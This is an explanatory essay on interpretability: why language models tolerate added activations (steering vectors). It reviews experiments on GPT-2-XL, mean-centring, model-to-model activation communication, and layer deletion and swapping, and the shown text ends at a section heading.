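# Why Language Models Trained on Single Inputs Tolerate Combined Activations

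## Combined activations and why they should surprise us

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is, given a text. Partway through this computation, the text exists only as long lists of numbers. Researchers can pause the computation, add numbers that the same model produced from a different text, and let it continue. The model often then produces fluent language that reflects both texts.

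*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart et al., 2023) reports a simple case with GPT-2-XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Given the words "I hate you because", the model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". The researchers then subtracted the model's internal state for "Hate" from its state for "Love" and added a multiple of the difference partway through the computation. The continuation became "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Nobody had trained the model to accept such additions. A family of methods for studying and controlling language models now relies on them, and researchers still disagree about why the additions work.

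### How a language model computes a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are single tokens, while rare words are split into several. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). A token often includes the space before a word, so " wedding" with its leading space is one token, and some of the prompts quoted below begin with a space for this reason.

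The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds information about the token's position in the text. In GPT-2-XL, each vector has 1,600 entries, and 48 layers update it one after another. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. A complete run from tokens to predictions is called a forward pass.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. At each position, it computes three vectors from the activation, each shorter than the activation itself, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. Information flows only forwards through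 the text, so the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point.

The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Because of the nonlinear function, the output for the sum of two inputs is generally not the sum of their separate outputs.

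Each part adds its result to the existing activation instead of overwriting it, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and every layer reads from it and writes to it. Before each part reads the stream, layer normalisation rescales the vector to a fixed size. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary token, and the model turns those scores into probabilities. To generate text, a program picks a token from the probabilities at the last position, appends it, and runs the model again.

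### What training measures

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers in those matrices. GPT-2-XL has about 1.5 billion weights. The training objective relies on the fact that the probability of a whole text equals the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. A model that predicts each next token well therefore assigns high probability to real text.

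*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives the training procedure in pseudocode. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_ℓ and weights θ, the loss is

loss(θ) = − Σ log P_θ(x_{t+1} | x₁, …, x_t), summed over t from 1 to ℓ − 1.

At every position the model pays a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of one half costs about 0.69, and a probability of 1% costs about 4.6. The procedure then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

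θ ← θ − η · ∇loss(θ),

where η is the size of the step. Radford and colleagues repeated this over slightly more than eight million web documents, about 40 gigabytes of text.

The formula contains only the final probabilities and the actual next tokens, so the activations in between can take any form that leads to good predictions. GPT-2's training handled 512 sequences at once, but it combined only their losses and never added an activation from one sequence to an activation from another.

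### Adding one text's activations to another's

Activation addition does that after training, without changing any weights. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional model whose residual stream holds one number per position instead of 1,600. The model continues the text "I love dogs", with the text " wedding" mixed in. Each text begins with a start-of-text marker at position 0.

The researcher first runs the model on " wedding" alone and records the activations just before layer 6. In the example they are −10 at the start marker and 36 at " wedding". These values form the steering vector. The researcher then starts a second forward pass on "I love dogs", stops it just before layer 6, and adds this vector position by position from the front.

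| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start marker | "I" | " love" | " dogs" |
| Activation for "I love dogs" | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| Recorded from " wedding" | −10 | 36 | none | none |
| Composed activation | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |

Layer 6 and every later layer then run as usual on the bottom row. The addition changes only the first two positions, but the next token after "I love dogs" depends on the last position, so the effect has to reach it through attention. In the fictional model, the number at " dogs" just before the final scores rises from 12 to 15.

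The user's main choices besides the prompt are the layer and the coefficient, which multiplies the steering vector before the addition. With a coefficient of 2, the values added above would be −20 and 72.

In practice Turner and colleagues usually worked with pairs of prompts, one for the quality they wanted and one for its opposite or for nothing in particular. If h₊ and h₋ are the activations of the two prompts and h is the activation of the text being continued, the composed activation is

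h + c · (h₊ − h₋),

where c is the coefficient. When the prompts differ in length, they pad the shorter one with spaces. Pairing has a convenient side effect at position 0. Nothing comes before the start marker, so its activation is identical in every text, and the subtraction cancels it. If the researcher in the example also ran a single space through the model and subtracted the result, position 0 would receive −10 − (−10), which is zero, and the start marker would keep its ordinary value.

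### The puzzle

Let f stand for the layers before the point of addition and g for everything after it. The model's ordinary output for a text x is g(f(x)). With prompts a and b behind the steering vector, activation addition computes instead

g( f(x) + c · [f(a) − f(b)] ).

Every term in the training loss applies g to f(x) for some real text x, and none applies g to a sum of activations from different texts. Two networks could therefore agree on every training text, and so have the same loss, even if one writes sensible prose from combined activations and the other writes gibberish.

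The loss does not directly constrain what g does at a sum of activations. But the same weights compute g everywhere, so training on real activations also determines its behaviour at all other points. We still need to explain why that behaviour is sensible.

A sentence absent from the training data still passes through f, and training has fitted g to the kind of output f produces. A researcher makes a combined activation by arithmetic outside the network, so a model's competence on new sentences does not explain why it tolerates combined activations. Continuity does not explain it either, because it guarantees small effects only for small changes. The steering vectors that work on GPT-2-XL are often as long as the activations they are added to, and sometimes several times longer.

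Turner and colleagues wrote that they were surprised forward passes could "compose" in this way. They noted that in most programs, "adding values to imprecisely targeted intermediate memory locations" would not give sensible results. Many programs, for example, store the address of a piece of data in memory, and the sum of two addresses points to an unrelated third place. Adding values does work when every operation is linear. An audio mixer that only amplifies and adds signals can take a second recording at any stage and will play both. A transformer also does a lot of addition, but its feed-forward activation functions, attention weights and layer normalisation are all nonlinear, so linearity does not guarantee that a sum of activations will produce a blend of two texts.

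There would be much less to explain if some ordinary prompt already produced the combined activation. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) shows that different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states, and it gives a method for recovering the exact prompt from those states. An ordinary activation therefore corresponds to only one prompt. The number of possible prompts is enormous but finite for any fixed maximum length, so the states that prompts can produce are separate points in a continuous space, with gaps between them.

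Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost surely produces an activation that no prompt produces. They consider the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation of any chosen prompt, as a function of the model's weights and the steering vector. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. It is not zero everywhere, so an exact match has probability zero. They prove this first for random steering vectors, then for the kind used in practice, the difference between two averages, provided that each average covers at least two prompts.

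The proviso excludes vectors made from a single pair of prompts, which can produce an exact match. Adding "Love" minus "Hate" with a coefficient of 1 to the activation for the text "Hate" gives exactly the activation for "Love". With other texts, the "Hate" terms don't cancel.

The theorem proves that the steered state is new to the model, but not that it is unusual in any way that matters to the later layers. A random nudge far too small to affect the output would also miss every point in a finite set. The important question for those layers is whether some ordinary activation lies close by, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

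### Where an explanation could lie

In 2023, the researchers who ran the GPT-2-XL experiments knew of only two vague ideas that might explain why models tolerate combined activations. One was feature linearity, the idea that a model codes concepts as directions in activation space, so that adding a vector adds a concept. The other was that dropout, the random zeroing of activations during training, had trained the network to correct internal errors. The researchers doubted that anyone was very confident in either idea.

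These ideas and the later ones differ in where they locate the cause. It may lie in the architecture. Every layer of a transformer reads from a shared stream and adds its output to it, so an addition from outside has the same form as the others. This explanation should apply to any network with the same architecture, whatever text it was trained on, and perhaps even to one with random weights.

The tolerance may instead come from structure that the model learns in training and that the architecture only makes possible. Both of the 2023 ideas are explanations of this kind. Turner and colleagues favoured feature linearity, specifically the hypothesis that a direction such as the one from hate to love stays roughly the same across many texts. If this is right, tolerance should grow during training and depend on which vector the researcher adds.

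The sum of two activations may also lie close to activations that ordinary text often produces, even though it matches none of them exactly. A sentence about a wedding at which someone loses their temper requires an activation that represents both weddings and anger, and a model trained on millions of web pages has processed many such mixtures. If the sum does lie close to these, the later layers would process it in the same way as they process ordinary text.

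## What tolerance means and how much of it models show

A model can tolerate a composed activation to very different degrees, and an explanation of one degree may not cover another. In the earlier example, a model continues "I love dogs" after a researcher has added activations from " wedding".

A model shows the weakest grade of tolerance, which we can call fluency, if it keeps writing grammatical, sensible text. It meets this standard even if the added vector has no effect on the later layers and the model keeps writing about dogs as before.

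Blending requires fluent text that also reflects the added content, such as a story about dogs at a wedding when a wedding vector is added to a prompt about dogs. The later layers must combine some information from the added vector with the prompt, but a little is enough for the model to mention weddings.

Parallel processing is far more demanding, because the model would have to do all the computation on each input that it would do on that input alone. If one input were "What is the capital of France?" and the other "What is 17 plus 5?", a single forward pass would have to produce both answers.

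Each grade needs its own test. To check fluency, researchers can measure how well the model still predicts unrelated text. To check blending, they can look for the added topic in its output or predictions. To establish parallel processing, they have to check the model's work on both inputs.

### Four ways to combine activations

Experiments also differ in how they combine the activations. Let h be the activation of the main text at some layer and position, and let a and b be activations from other texts at the same layer.

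| Operation | Resulting activation |
|---|---|
| Adding a whole state | h + c · a |
| Adding a difference | h + c · (a − b) |
| Averaging | (h + a) / 2 |
| Replacing | a |

Adding a whole state is similar to averaging. The sum h + c · a points in the same direction as a weighted average in which h has weight 1/(1 + c) and a has weight c/(1 + c). Layer normalisation discards the length, so the next part of the model to read the stream receives the same input either way. With a coefficient of 10, the added state has 10/11 of the weight.

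Replacing differs from the other three operations because the model itself produced the vector a from a real text, so a is an ordinary activation. Only its surroundings are new, because the other positions still hold activations from the main text. This makes replacing a useful comparison for the other operations, and researchers also use it in its own right. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes an experiment on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The researchers prompt each model to answer without any reasoning, and replace the activation at the prompt's last position with one from the same model's step-by-step reasoning about the same question. They then check whether the model answers correctly.

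### Measurements on GPT-2-XL

Turner and colleagues chose each of their striking sample completions from three attempts, so their perplexity measurements are better evidence. Perplexity summarises the average loss per token, and it is lower when a model predicts a text better. The ratio of the steered model's perplexity to the unsteered model's is below 1 when steering has made the text easier to predict.

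The researchers had GPT-4 write a summary of recent trends in the wedding industry and another about the shipping industry, then split both summaries into sentences. They ran GPT-2-XL on every sentence with and without a steering vector, the difference between " weddings" and a space. When they added the vector before layer 16 with a coefficient of 1, the ratio was 0.875 on sentences about weddings and 0.994 on unrelated ones. As blending requires, the model assigned higher probability to the sentences about weddings and predicted the unrelated ones as well as before.

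The effect was also narrow. After the words "I'm excited because I'm going to a", the vector made " wedding" the most probable next token. That token contributed 0.781 to the KL divergence, a measure of how much the vector changed the predictions overall. The next largest contribution, from the first piece of " bridal", was 0.024. This shift towards one topic is not evidence of parallel processing, because it requires very little of what the model computes about the added text.

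Turner and colleagues tested whether activation addition is only an indirect way to insert a word. If it is, adding the vector for " weddings" should have the same effect as writing "weddings" at the start of the text. They ran the unmodified model on the same sentences with the word in front. To keep the comparison fair, they put a space in front of the sentences they steered.

| Perplexity ratio | Wedding sentences | Unrelated sentences |
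|---|---|---|
| Adding the vector | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| Prepending the word | 0.890 | 1.132 |

The extra word and the vector helped about equally with the wedding sentences. But the word raised perplexity on unrelated sentences by 13%, while the vector left it almost unchanged. The vector therefore does not act like an inserted token, which would have raised perplexity as much as the word did.

The added vector might still act as a faint version of a word, which is something no prompt can contain. In another experiment, the researchers took the vectors that GPT-2-XL looks up for "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer has processed them, and added ten times their difference before layer 20. The completions were hardly angrier than usual, whereas the same difference recorded just before layer 20 made them plainly abusive. The looked-up vectors are much shorter, which could account for part of the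 gap, so the researchers also tried a vector from just before layer 2, lengthened to match the one from layer 20. It worked better than the looked-up vectors but still seemed weaker than the one from layer 20. The researchers judged this by reading completions, which is weaker evidence than the perplexity ratios. The results suggest that the first 20 layers compute something about anger that is not in the word's looked-up vector, and that the later layers use it.

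### Where the additions fail

The effect depends heavily on the layer where the vector is added. Adding it before layer 9 or an earlier layer made the shipping sentences harder to predict, and the steered model tended to repeat wedding words and little else. Adding it between layers 10 and 17 made wedding sentences easier to predict without making the others harder. Turner and colleagues found the same pattern when they used descriptions of Macedonia and a recipe for vegan banana bread as the unrelated text. At layer 16, coefficients above 3 began to do damage. Several of their showcase examples used coefficients between 4 and 15, and they acknowledged that some of these probably made the model worse.

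The position of the addition matters too. In one experiment with the prompt "I went up to my friend and said", researchers added the activation difference between " wedding" and a space at the front, middle or end of the prompt, before layer 6, and generated 100 completions for each position. Completions averaged 0.70 wedding words with the addition at the front, 0.81 in the middle and 0.87 at the end. The front and middle additions left the text coherent, but the end addition often broke the grammar where the completion began.

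A stronger addition at the end, with a coefficient of 4, changed the most likely next tokens after "said" from quotation marks, a colon and "I" to "party", "ceremony", "dress", "with" and "photographer". These words follow naturally from " wedding" but not from "said", so the model was continuing the wrong text. Turner and colleagues suspected that a change to the last position leaves the model no time to recover. A vector at the front can affect the next token only through attention, which passes on selected information, while a vector at the end is part of the activation that the model turns into a prediction. A shortage of layers can't explain the difference, because 42 layers follow the addition wherever it is made.

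Adding an instruction also failed. To make GPT-2-XL follow every "goose" with the phrase "aaaahhhh", the researchers added the activations for an instruction to do so, minus those for a neutral sentence about geese, before layer 10. The model mentioned geese and then produced disconnected fragments about hands and dying. To obey, it would have had to use the relation between the word and the phrase, which requires much more information from the added text than its topic. The failure is therefore evidence against anything close to parallel processing, but only weak evidence, because GPT-2-XL was not trained to follow instructions and might have failed with the same sentence in its prompt.

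Some failures are due to the choice of vector. Turner and colleagues tried for about an hour to make the model write French, without success. When they steered with the difference between "Je m'appelle" and "My name is", the model explained that "appelle" is a mare. A commenter then found a vector that worked, using three English sentences from Wikipedia and their French translations. The commenter made hybrids that began in English and switched to French at different points, then summed 56 differences, each between a hybrid and its English original.

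With this vector, GPT-2-small, the smallest version of GPT-2, switched from English to French-looking text mid-passage. When the original researchers tried it on GPT-2-XL, they got scattered French words from layer 6 and a fairly quick switch from layer 20. Neither model can write coherent French even without steering, so the added content influenced the text without making it fluent. The sum was so large that it probably made up more than 90% of the activations it changed, which is closer to replacing them than to blending with them. Still, the result shows that failing to find a vector is poor evidence that none exists.

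### Why differences work better than whole states

Turner and colleagues generally got better results from pairs of prompts than from single ones. When they added ten times the activations for "Love" before layer 6 without subtracting anything, the completions were not very loving. Activations share a large common component whatever the text, so they are not centered on zero, which may be one reason for this result.

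Write the activation of a text x as h(x) = m + r(x), where m is the mean over many texts and r(x) is the remainder specific to x. Adding a whole state gives

h(x) + c · h(a) = (1 + c) · m + r(x) + c · r(a),

while adding a difference gives

h(x) + c · [h(a) − h(b)] = m + r(x) + c · [r(a) − r(b)].

Adding the whole state a with a coefficient of 5 gives a sum with six copies of the mean but only one of r(x), so the prompt's own content shrinks to a sixth of its usual size relative to the mean. If the difference a - b is added instead, the mean cancels in the subtraction, so the sum has only the prompt's own copy of the mean and the prompt's content keeps its usual proportion to it. The subtraction also removes anything else a and b share. If a is the average over sports stories and b the average over stories of all kinds, the difference keeps what is particular to sport and drops what is common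 to all stories.

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) turned this argument into a method in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*. They average the activations over many texts with the desired quality, so that the peculiarities of each text tend to cancel. They then subtract the average over a sample of ordinary training text, which approximates m. This method doesn't require an opposite prompt.

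They first checked which vocabulary tokens their vectors most resembled at layer 29 of GPT-2-XL. Before they subtracted the shared mean, it hid the genre, so the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all had the same top five tokens, beginning with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After the subtraction, the top tokens included "enchanted" and "mystical" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

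Jorgensen and colleagues then tested six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense, on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. They added vectors at the last position of the prompt. At layer 15, accuracy was 45.7% with the mean subtracted and 29.2% without. These gains show that adding a vector at the last position does not always ruin the output, at least when the task needs only a short answer.

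The shared mean is only part of the explanation, however. Subtracting it did not help at every layer, and the size of the common component at a layer did not predict where it would help. A reader of the GPT-2-XL results ran a small blind trial comparing five times "Love" with five times the difference "Love" minus "Hate". "Love" alone produced the more loving text 15 times and the difference did so 12 times, while each produced the more coherent text 13 times.

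The software removes only the average of the entries within each vector, which GPT-2's layer normalisation subtracts anyway. The reader had first supposed that it removed the mean over texts, which would have fitted the argument. But that mean was still there, and the whole state worked as well as the difference. Turner and colleagues replied that their evidence for pairing had come from other prompts, but they had no experiment to cite. The measurements on GPT-J are therefore the better support for subtraction, and they show that its benefit varies with the layer.

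### Mixing whole states in other models

Combining whole states can work surprisingly well in a different kind of transformer. *Activation adding experiments with FLAN-T5*, an informal write-up from 2023, describes tests on two small FLAN-T5 models, which Google had trained to follow instructions. Each has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the output. The experimenter trained one model further to list the ingredients of dishes and the other to describe how people would feel in various situations, then added the activations for one question to the encoder's activations for another.

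In one test, the main question was about winning a poetry competition and the added one was about breaking a leg. With a coefficient of 0.1 at the ninth of 12 encoder layers, the answer still expressed only elation. With a coefficient of 1, the model wrote of pain and surprise, but also of triumph at having come through a hard test of body and mind. With a coefficient of 10, it wrote mainly of pain and shock. These results match the weighted average, which predicts an even mixture at 1 and almost complete dominance by the added question at 10.

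The outputs were fluent and many blended the inputs, but this was far from parallel processing. Combining the inputs for Mexican tacos and chicken pie produced a single ingredient list with chicken, tortillas, lettuce and sour cream. It lacked the cheese and salsa the model listed for tacos alone, and the flour and butter it listed for the pie. Other mixtures at a coefficient of 1 showed no trace of the added question. The further training also helped with fluency, because it had taught each model to write one kind of short answer. Additions in the decoder often produced grammatical errors.

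*Activation adding experiments with llama-7b*, a follow-up by the same experimenter, used a larger model with the same general design as GPT-2 and added only the output of the attention part at one layer. The model completed "My favourite food is" with "a veggie burger" when the prompt was mixed with a text about being vegan and liking animals at a coefficient of 10, which is a sensible blend. When "The capital of Germany is" was mixed with a list of French foods at a coefficient of 17, the model answered Paris, so the added content overrode a fact.

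Adding the attention output almost always gave more intelligible text than adding the full layer's output. The shared mean may be part of the reason, because the full layer's output contains everything that has accumulated in the stream, while the attention output contains only one layer's contribution. Additions at early layers either did almost nothing or made the text nonsensical. Early additions also did the most damage in GPT-2-XL.

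### Passing information between models

These examples depend on someone's judgement of what counts as a good mixture. Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, set a task with a right answer. One copy of a model receives a fact, such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens." A second copy receives only the question "Which country is Alice located in?" The researchers combine the two copies' activations at the last position after layer 26, and the second copy finishes its forward pass from the result and answers. In another game, the first copy receives news about several companies and the second must choose one to invest in.

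| Accuracy (%) | Countries, 3B model | Countries, 8B model | Investments, 3B model | Investments, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0 | 2 | 38.6 | 54.3 |
| Adding | 34 | 71 | 50.0 | 85.7 |
| Averaging | 36 | 70 | 80.0 | 92.9 |
| Replacing | 78 | 83 | 90.0 | 95.7 |
| Written message | 69 | 77 | 74.3 | 85.7 |
| One model with both texts | 84 | 86 | 100 | 100 |

The models were Llama 3.2, with 3 billion weights, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. Adding or averaging activations let the larger model answer about 70% of the country questions, compared with 2% without communication. This blending is more demanding than a change of topic, because the answer must combine a particular fact from one text with a question from another. It is not parallel processing, because the first text only had to supply one fact and nobody tested whether the model could still continue that text.

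Replacing worked best throughout. Ramesh and Li suggest this is because a replaced activation is always one the model could have produced, while a sum is about twice the usual length. Length cannot be the main reason in the countries game, because an average does not have the excess length and still scored almost the same as the sum. Length may matter more in the investment game, where the smaller model did much better with averages than with sums.

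Replacement may also work best partly because a sum or an average gives the first text only half the weight. The other half goes to the second copy's own last activation, which was formed without the fact. Replacing that activation loses little, because the second copy's earlier positions still hold the question. This could be true whether or not sums are hard for the model to process.

Adding worked less well when the two models were different. Ramesh and Li also put activations from the 3-billion-weight model into the larger one while both worked on the same exam questions. The smaller model's vectors have 3,072 entries and the larger model's have 4,096, so they changed only the last 3,072 entries of the larger model's vectors. On high-school psychology, replacing at the last position raised the larger model's score from 65% to 85%. Adding there left it at 65%, and adding at every position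 cut it to 35%. But on college biology, adding at every position raised the score from 50% to 61%.

### How reliable the effects are across models

Successful demonstrations on a few models may give too favourable a picture. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of transferring a task to a prompt without examples. They used up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, and 11 tasks such as finding antonyms and translating words. One method averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts with examples, builds a "function vector" from these averages, and adds it to the residual stream. The other takes the full activation from a prompt with five examples, called a "task vector", and uses it to replace an activation in the prompt without examples.

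The baseline for each pair of a model and a task was the model's accuracy with five examples in its prompt. With standard settings, function vectors reached at least 90% of that baseline in 20% of the pairs. A search over layers, strengths and numbers of attention heads raised the figure to 52%. Task vectors reached the same threshold in 35% of the pairs, after a search over layers only. Even after the wider search, function vectors failed to reach half of the baseline in about a quarter of the pairs.

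These are failures of blending. Da Silva and colleagues scored only whether the most likely next token was the right answer, so a model that failed may still have written fluent text. The methods differ in too many ways to compare adding and replacing fairly, but task vectors often failed to make the model do the task even though the activation they insert comes from a real prompt. Some steering failures must therefore have causes other than the strangeness of a composed activation.

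The researchers also looked for a pattern in the number of layers and attention heads, the activation function and other design features, but found none that explained which models responded well. This is some evidence against the idea that architecture alone determines whether an addition has its intended effect, though the models also differed in their training.

Averages over many prompts can hide further failures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that a vector with the right effect on average often has no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual prompts. Strong steering can also degrade the text. Blending is therefore common but unreliable across contexts.

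### How close models come to parallel processing

The closest example is *Superposed Decoding* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a method for writing several drafts at once. It begins with three possible continuations of the same text. At each step, it looks up the vector for the latest token of each draft and averages the three, giving more weight to the more probable drafts. It feeds this average to Llama-2-7B as if it were a single token. One forward pass produces one set of next-token probabilities, which the method uses to extend all three drafts before keeping the three best results.

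The method relies on the model being roughly linear. If f stands for the model's processing, z₁ to z₃ for the token vectors and γ₁ to γ₃ for their weights, it needs

f(γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃) ≈ γ₁f(z₁) + γ₂f(z₂) + γ₃f(z₃).

Shen and colleagues compared the two sides by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The mean similarity stayed at 0.6 or above for the first ten tokens. After that, the drafts drifted too far from what the model would have written separately. Activations share a large mean, so even unrelated ones can point in similar directions, which makes a value of 0.6 less impressive than it may seem.

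The drafts were reasonably good. Their average perplexities under a larger model, Llama-2-70B, were 5.03, 7.97 and 10.05, compared with 5.17 for text from a standard sampling method. But Llama-2-7B did not distinguish between the drafts by itself, because it gave the same next-token probabilities for all three. A separate table of common word sequences, compiled from 200,000 documents, helped match tokens to drafts. The drafts also had the same opening and often differed by a single word, such as "struck" or "hit" in a sentence about the Titanic and an iceberg.

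One forward pass can therefore carry several versions of nearly the same text for about ten tokens, with outside help to separate them. Handling two unrelated texts would be much harder. Models can also assign probability to the answers of several tasks at once, which researchers call task superposition, but this mixture comes from an ordinary prompt rather than from adding activations together.

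## The residual stream as a running sum

Every part of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so activations are sums even without any intervention. Each later part reads the stream linearly, by multiplying it by a matrix. Training therefore fits the layers to sums of many contributions. According to the architectural explanation of tolerance, a steering vector is one more such contribution, so the later layers can process it like the rest.

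A model's code shows that its layers add their outputs to the residual stream and read from it through matrices. But layers that work on the sums produced in training may fail on a sum that never occurred there.

### The sum written out

Let h₀ be the vector that the model looks up for a token and its position, and let a_l and m_l be the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of layer l. After L layers, the stream at that position holds

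h_L = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L).

For GPT-2-XL this sum has 97 terms, the starting vector and two outputs from each of 48 layers. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer work independently, so the attention output is itself a sum with one term per head. The feed-forward output is also a sum, with one term per neuron. A neuron here is one of the numbers that the nonlinear function in the middle of the feed-forward part produces. Each neuron adds a fixed vector from the weights to the stream, multiplied by the neuron's current value, which depends on the text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". So an ordinary forward pass already contains thousands of small activation additions.

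A steering vector has the same make-up, because the activations behind it are running sums too. Take a neuron in a layer before the point of addition, with value n(x) on the prompt and n(a) and n(b) on the two texts behind the steering vector. The composed activation contains the neuron's fixed vector in the amount

n(x) + c · [n(a) − n(b)].

The later layers have processed these components before, but perhaps not in these amounts. GPT-2's nonlinear function never returns a value below about −0.17. If a neuron has the value 0 on x, 0 on a and 3 on b, a coefficient of 1 gives −3, which the neuron could not produce itself. This matters less than it seems because the later layers receive only the total. A single feed-forward part typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so many different sets of amounts lead to the same total.

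Reading the stream through a matrix W also preserves addition, since W(h + v) = Wh + Wv. Elhage and colleagues multiply one layer's write matrix by a later layer's read matrix and call the product "virtual weights". This product measures how much the later layer picks up from the earlier one, however many layers lie between them. The stream itself doesn't alter a contribution, so it persists until some layer writes its negative. The researchers saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear contributions this way.

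Trained models do use the stream this way. *Talking Heads* traces a mechanism in two language models that suppresses selected items from the context, and finds that earlier layers write into small subspaces (limited sets of directions in the stream) that later layers read. An added vector can therefore affect a later part of the model only if it has a component along the directions that part reads. This would help two sets of content share one stream without much interference.

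Elhage and colleagues' framework, however, leaves out layer normalisation because it amounts to a linear map apart from a scale factor that varies with the input. They also worked mainly with one- and two-layer models that had no feed-forward parts, because they had much less success in understanding the feed-forward parts.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose the stream holds only two numbers, which become the model's scores for the next words "dogs" and "wedding". The prompt leaves the stream at (1, 0), and a researcher adds a multiple of v = (0, 2). A single neuron then adds the two numbers and subtracts 2. The neuron's value is the result if positive and 0 otherwise, and it adds this value times (2, 0) to the stream.

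| Coefficient | Stream after the addition | Neuron's value | Final scores | Change carried by the stream | Change made by the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | none | none |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | (3, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 4) | 3 | (7, 4) | (0, 4) | (6, 0) |
| −1 | (1, −2) | 0 | (1, −2) | (0, −2) | none |

The stream carries the added vector to the output unchanged, so doubling the coefficient doubles this part of the effect. The neuron outputs 0 for the prompt alone and would also output 0 for v alone, but its output is positive when the two are combined. Doubling the coefficient triples that output, and reversing the coefficient's sign reduces it to 0.

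In a real model, let F_l stand for everything that layer l adds to the stream. If the addition comes just after layer q, the final vector changes by

c · v + Σ [F_l(after the addition) − F_l(before it)], summed over the layers l > q.

The architecture guarantees only the term c · v. The neuron in the example happened to raise the score for "dogs", which did no harm. If it had written (0, −2) instead, it would have cancelled the addition at a coefficient of 1 and reversed it at a coefficient of 2.

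The direct path is the uninterrupted route to the output. Elhage and colleagues point out that along this path, a token's starting vector can affect only predictions that depend on the current token alone, such as "Obama" after "Barack". This fits the earlier failure, in which a strong addition at the last position made GPT-2-XL continue " wedding" instead of the prompt. The added activation was recorded from " wedding", so it contains that token's starting vector as one of its terms.

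But the direct path cannot explain the effect of additions at the front of a prompt, where most of the successful ones were made. Along that path, an added vector changes only the predictions at the front positions, which the continuation does not use, so the effect must pass through attention. If a head's attention weights stayed constant (and ignoring layer normalisation), the vector would add an extra term to the head's weighted sum. But the weights also change, because the head computes them from the altered activations.

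### Removing and reordering the terms

If the layers can work with altered totals, a model should still work when one layer's contribution is missing. In a 2016 experiment, researchers deleted single layers from image classifiers. Networks with residual connections, in which layers add to a running sum, kept working, while convolutional networks without them did not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes this result and repeats the deletions in a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other layer barely raised perplexity.

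Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. But deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them.

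The swaps are more relevant to activation addition than the deletions. Call two neighbouring layers F and G. In the usual order they produce

h + F(h) + G(h + F(h)),

and in the reverse order

h + G(h) + F(h + G(h)).

Applying layers F and G to h in either order gives a result close to h + F(h) + G(h) if neither layer's output much affects what the other computes. After a swap, G's input lacks F's output, which was always present in training, and F's input includes G's output, which was never there. A model that still works after the swap therefore tolerates at least one kind of addition that was absent in training.

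Later work has shown that such robustness involves more than one property. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) distinguishes exchanging two layers from replacing one with a copy of the other. Replacement loses one layer's computation and runs the other's twice, while an exchange keeps both. In GPT-2-Medium, 98 of the 276 possible pairs passed the replacement test with a KL divergence below 0.10, but the divergence for the first two layers was 2.60. In Qwen3-8B, a much larger and newer model, neighbouring layers averaged 1.13. Exchanging layers never disturbed the output more than replacing them did.

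Garcia also followed two Pythia models through training and found that the gap between the tests grew from initialisation onwards. The architecture is the same at every stage, so training must produce the gap. When Garcia removed layers from Qwen3-8B, choosing them by the exchange test did several times less damage than choosing them by the replacement test. The choice of test made no difference in Llama-3.1-8B, although it has the same kind of running sum.

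These experiments are weaker evidence for tolerance of steering than they may appear. A single middle layer of a deep model usually contributes a small part of the total, while a steering vector is often as long as the activation it changes. When layers are swapped, every term also still comes from the text the model is reading, whereas steering adds terms from another text. Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections make a model resemble a collection of shallow networks that together determine the output, so that no single path is essential. They could not separate this from other possible causes, including dropout in GPT-2's training.

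### Contributions that keep their meaning

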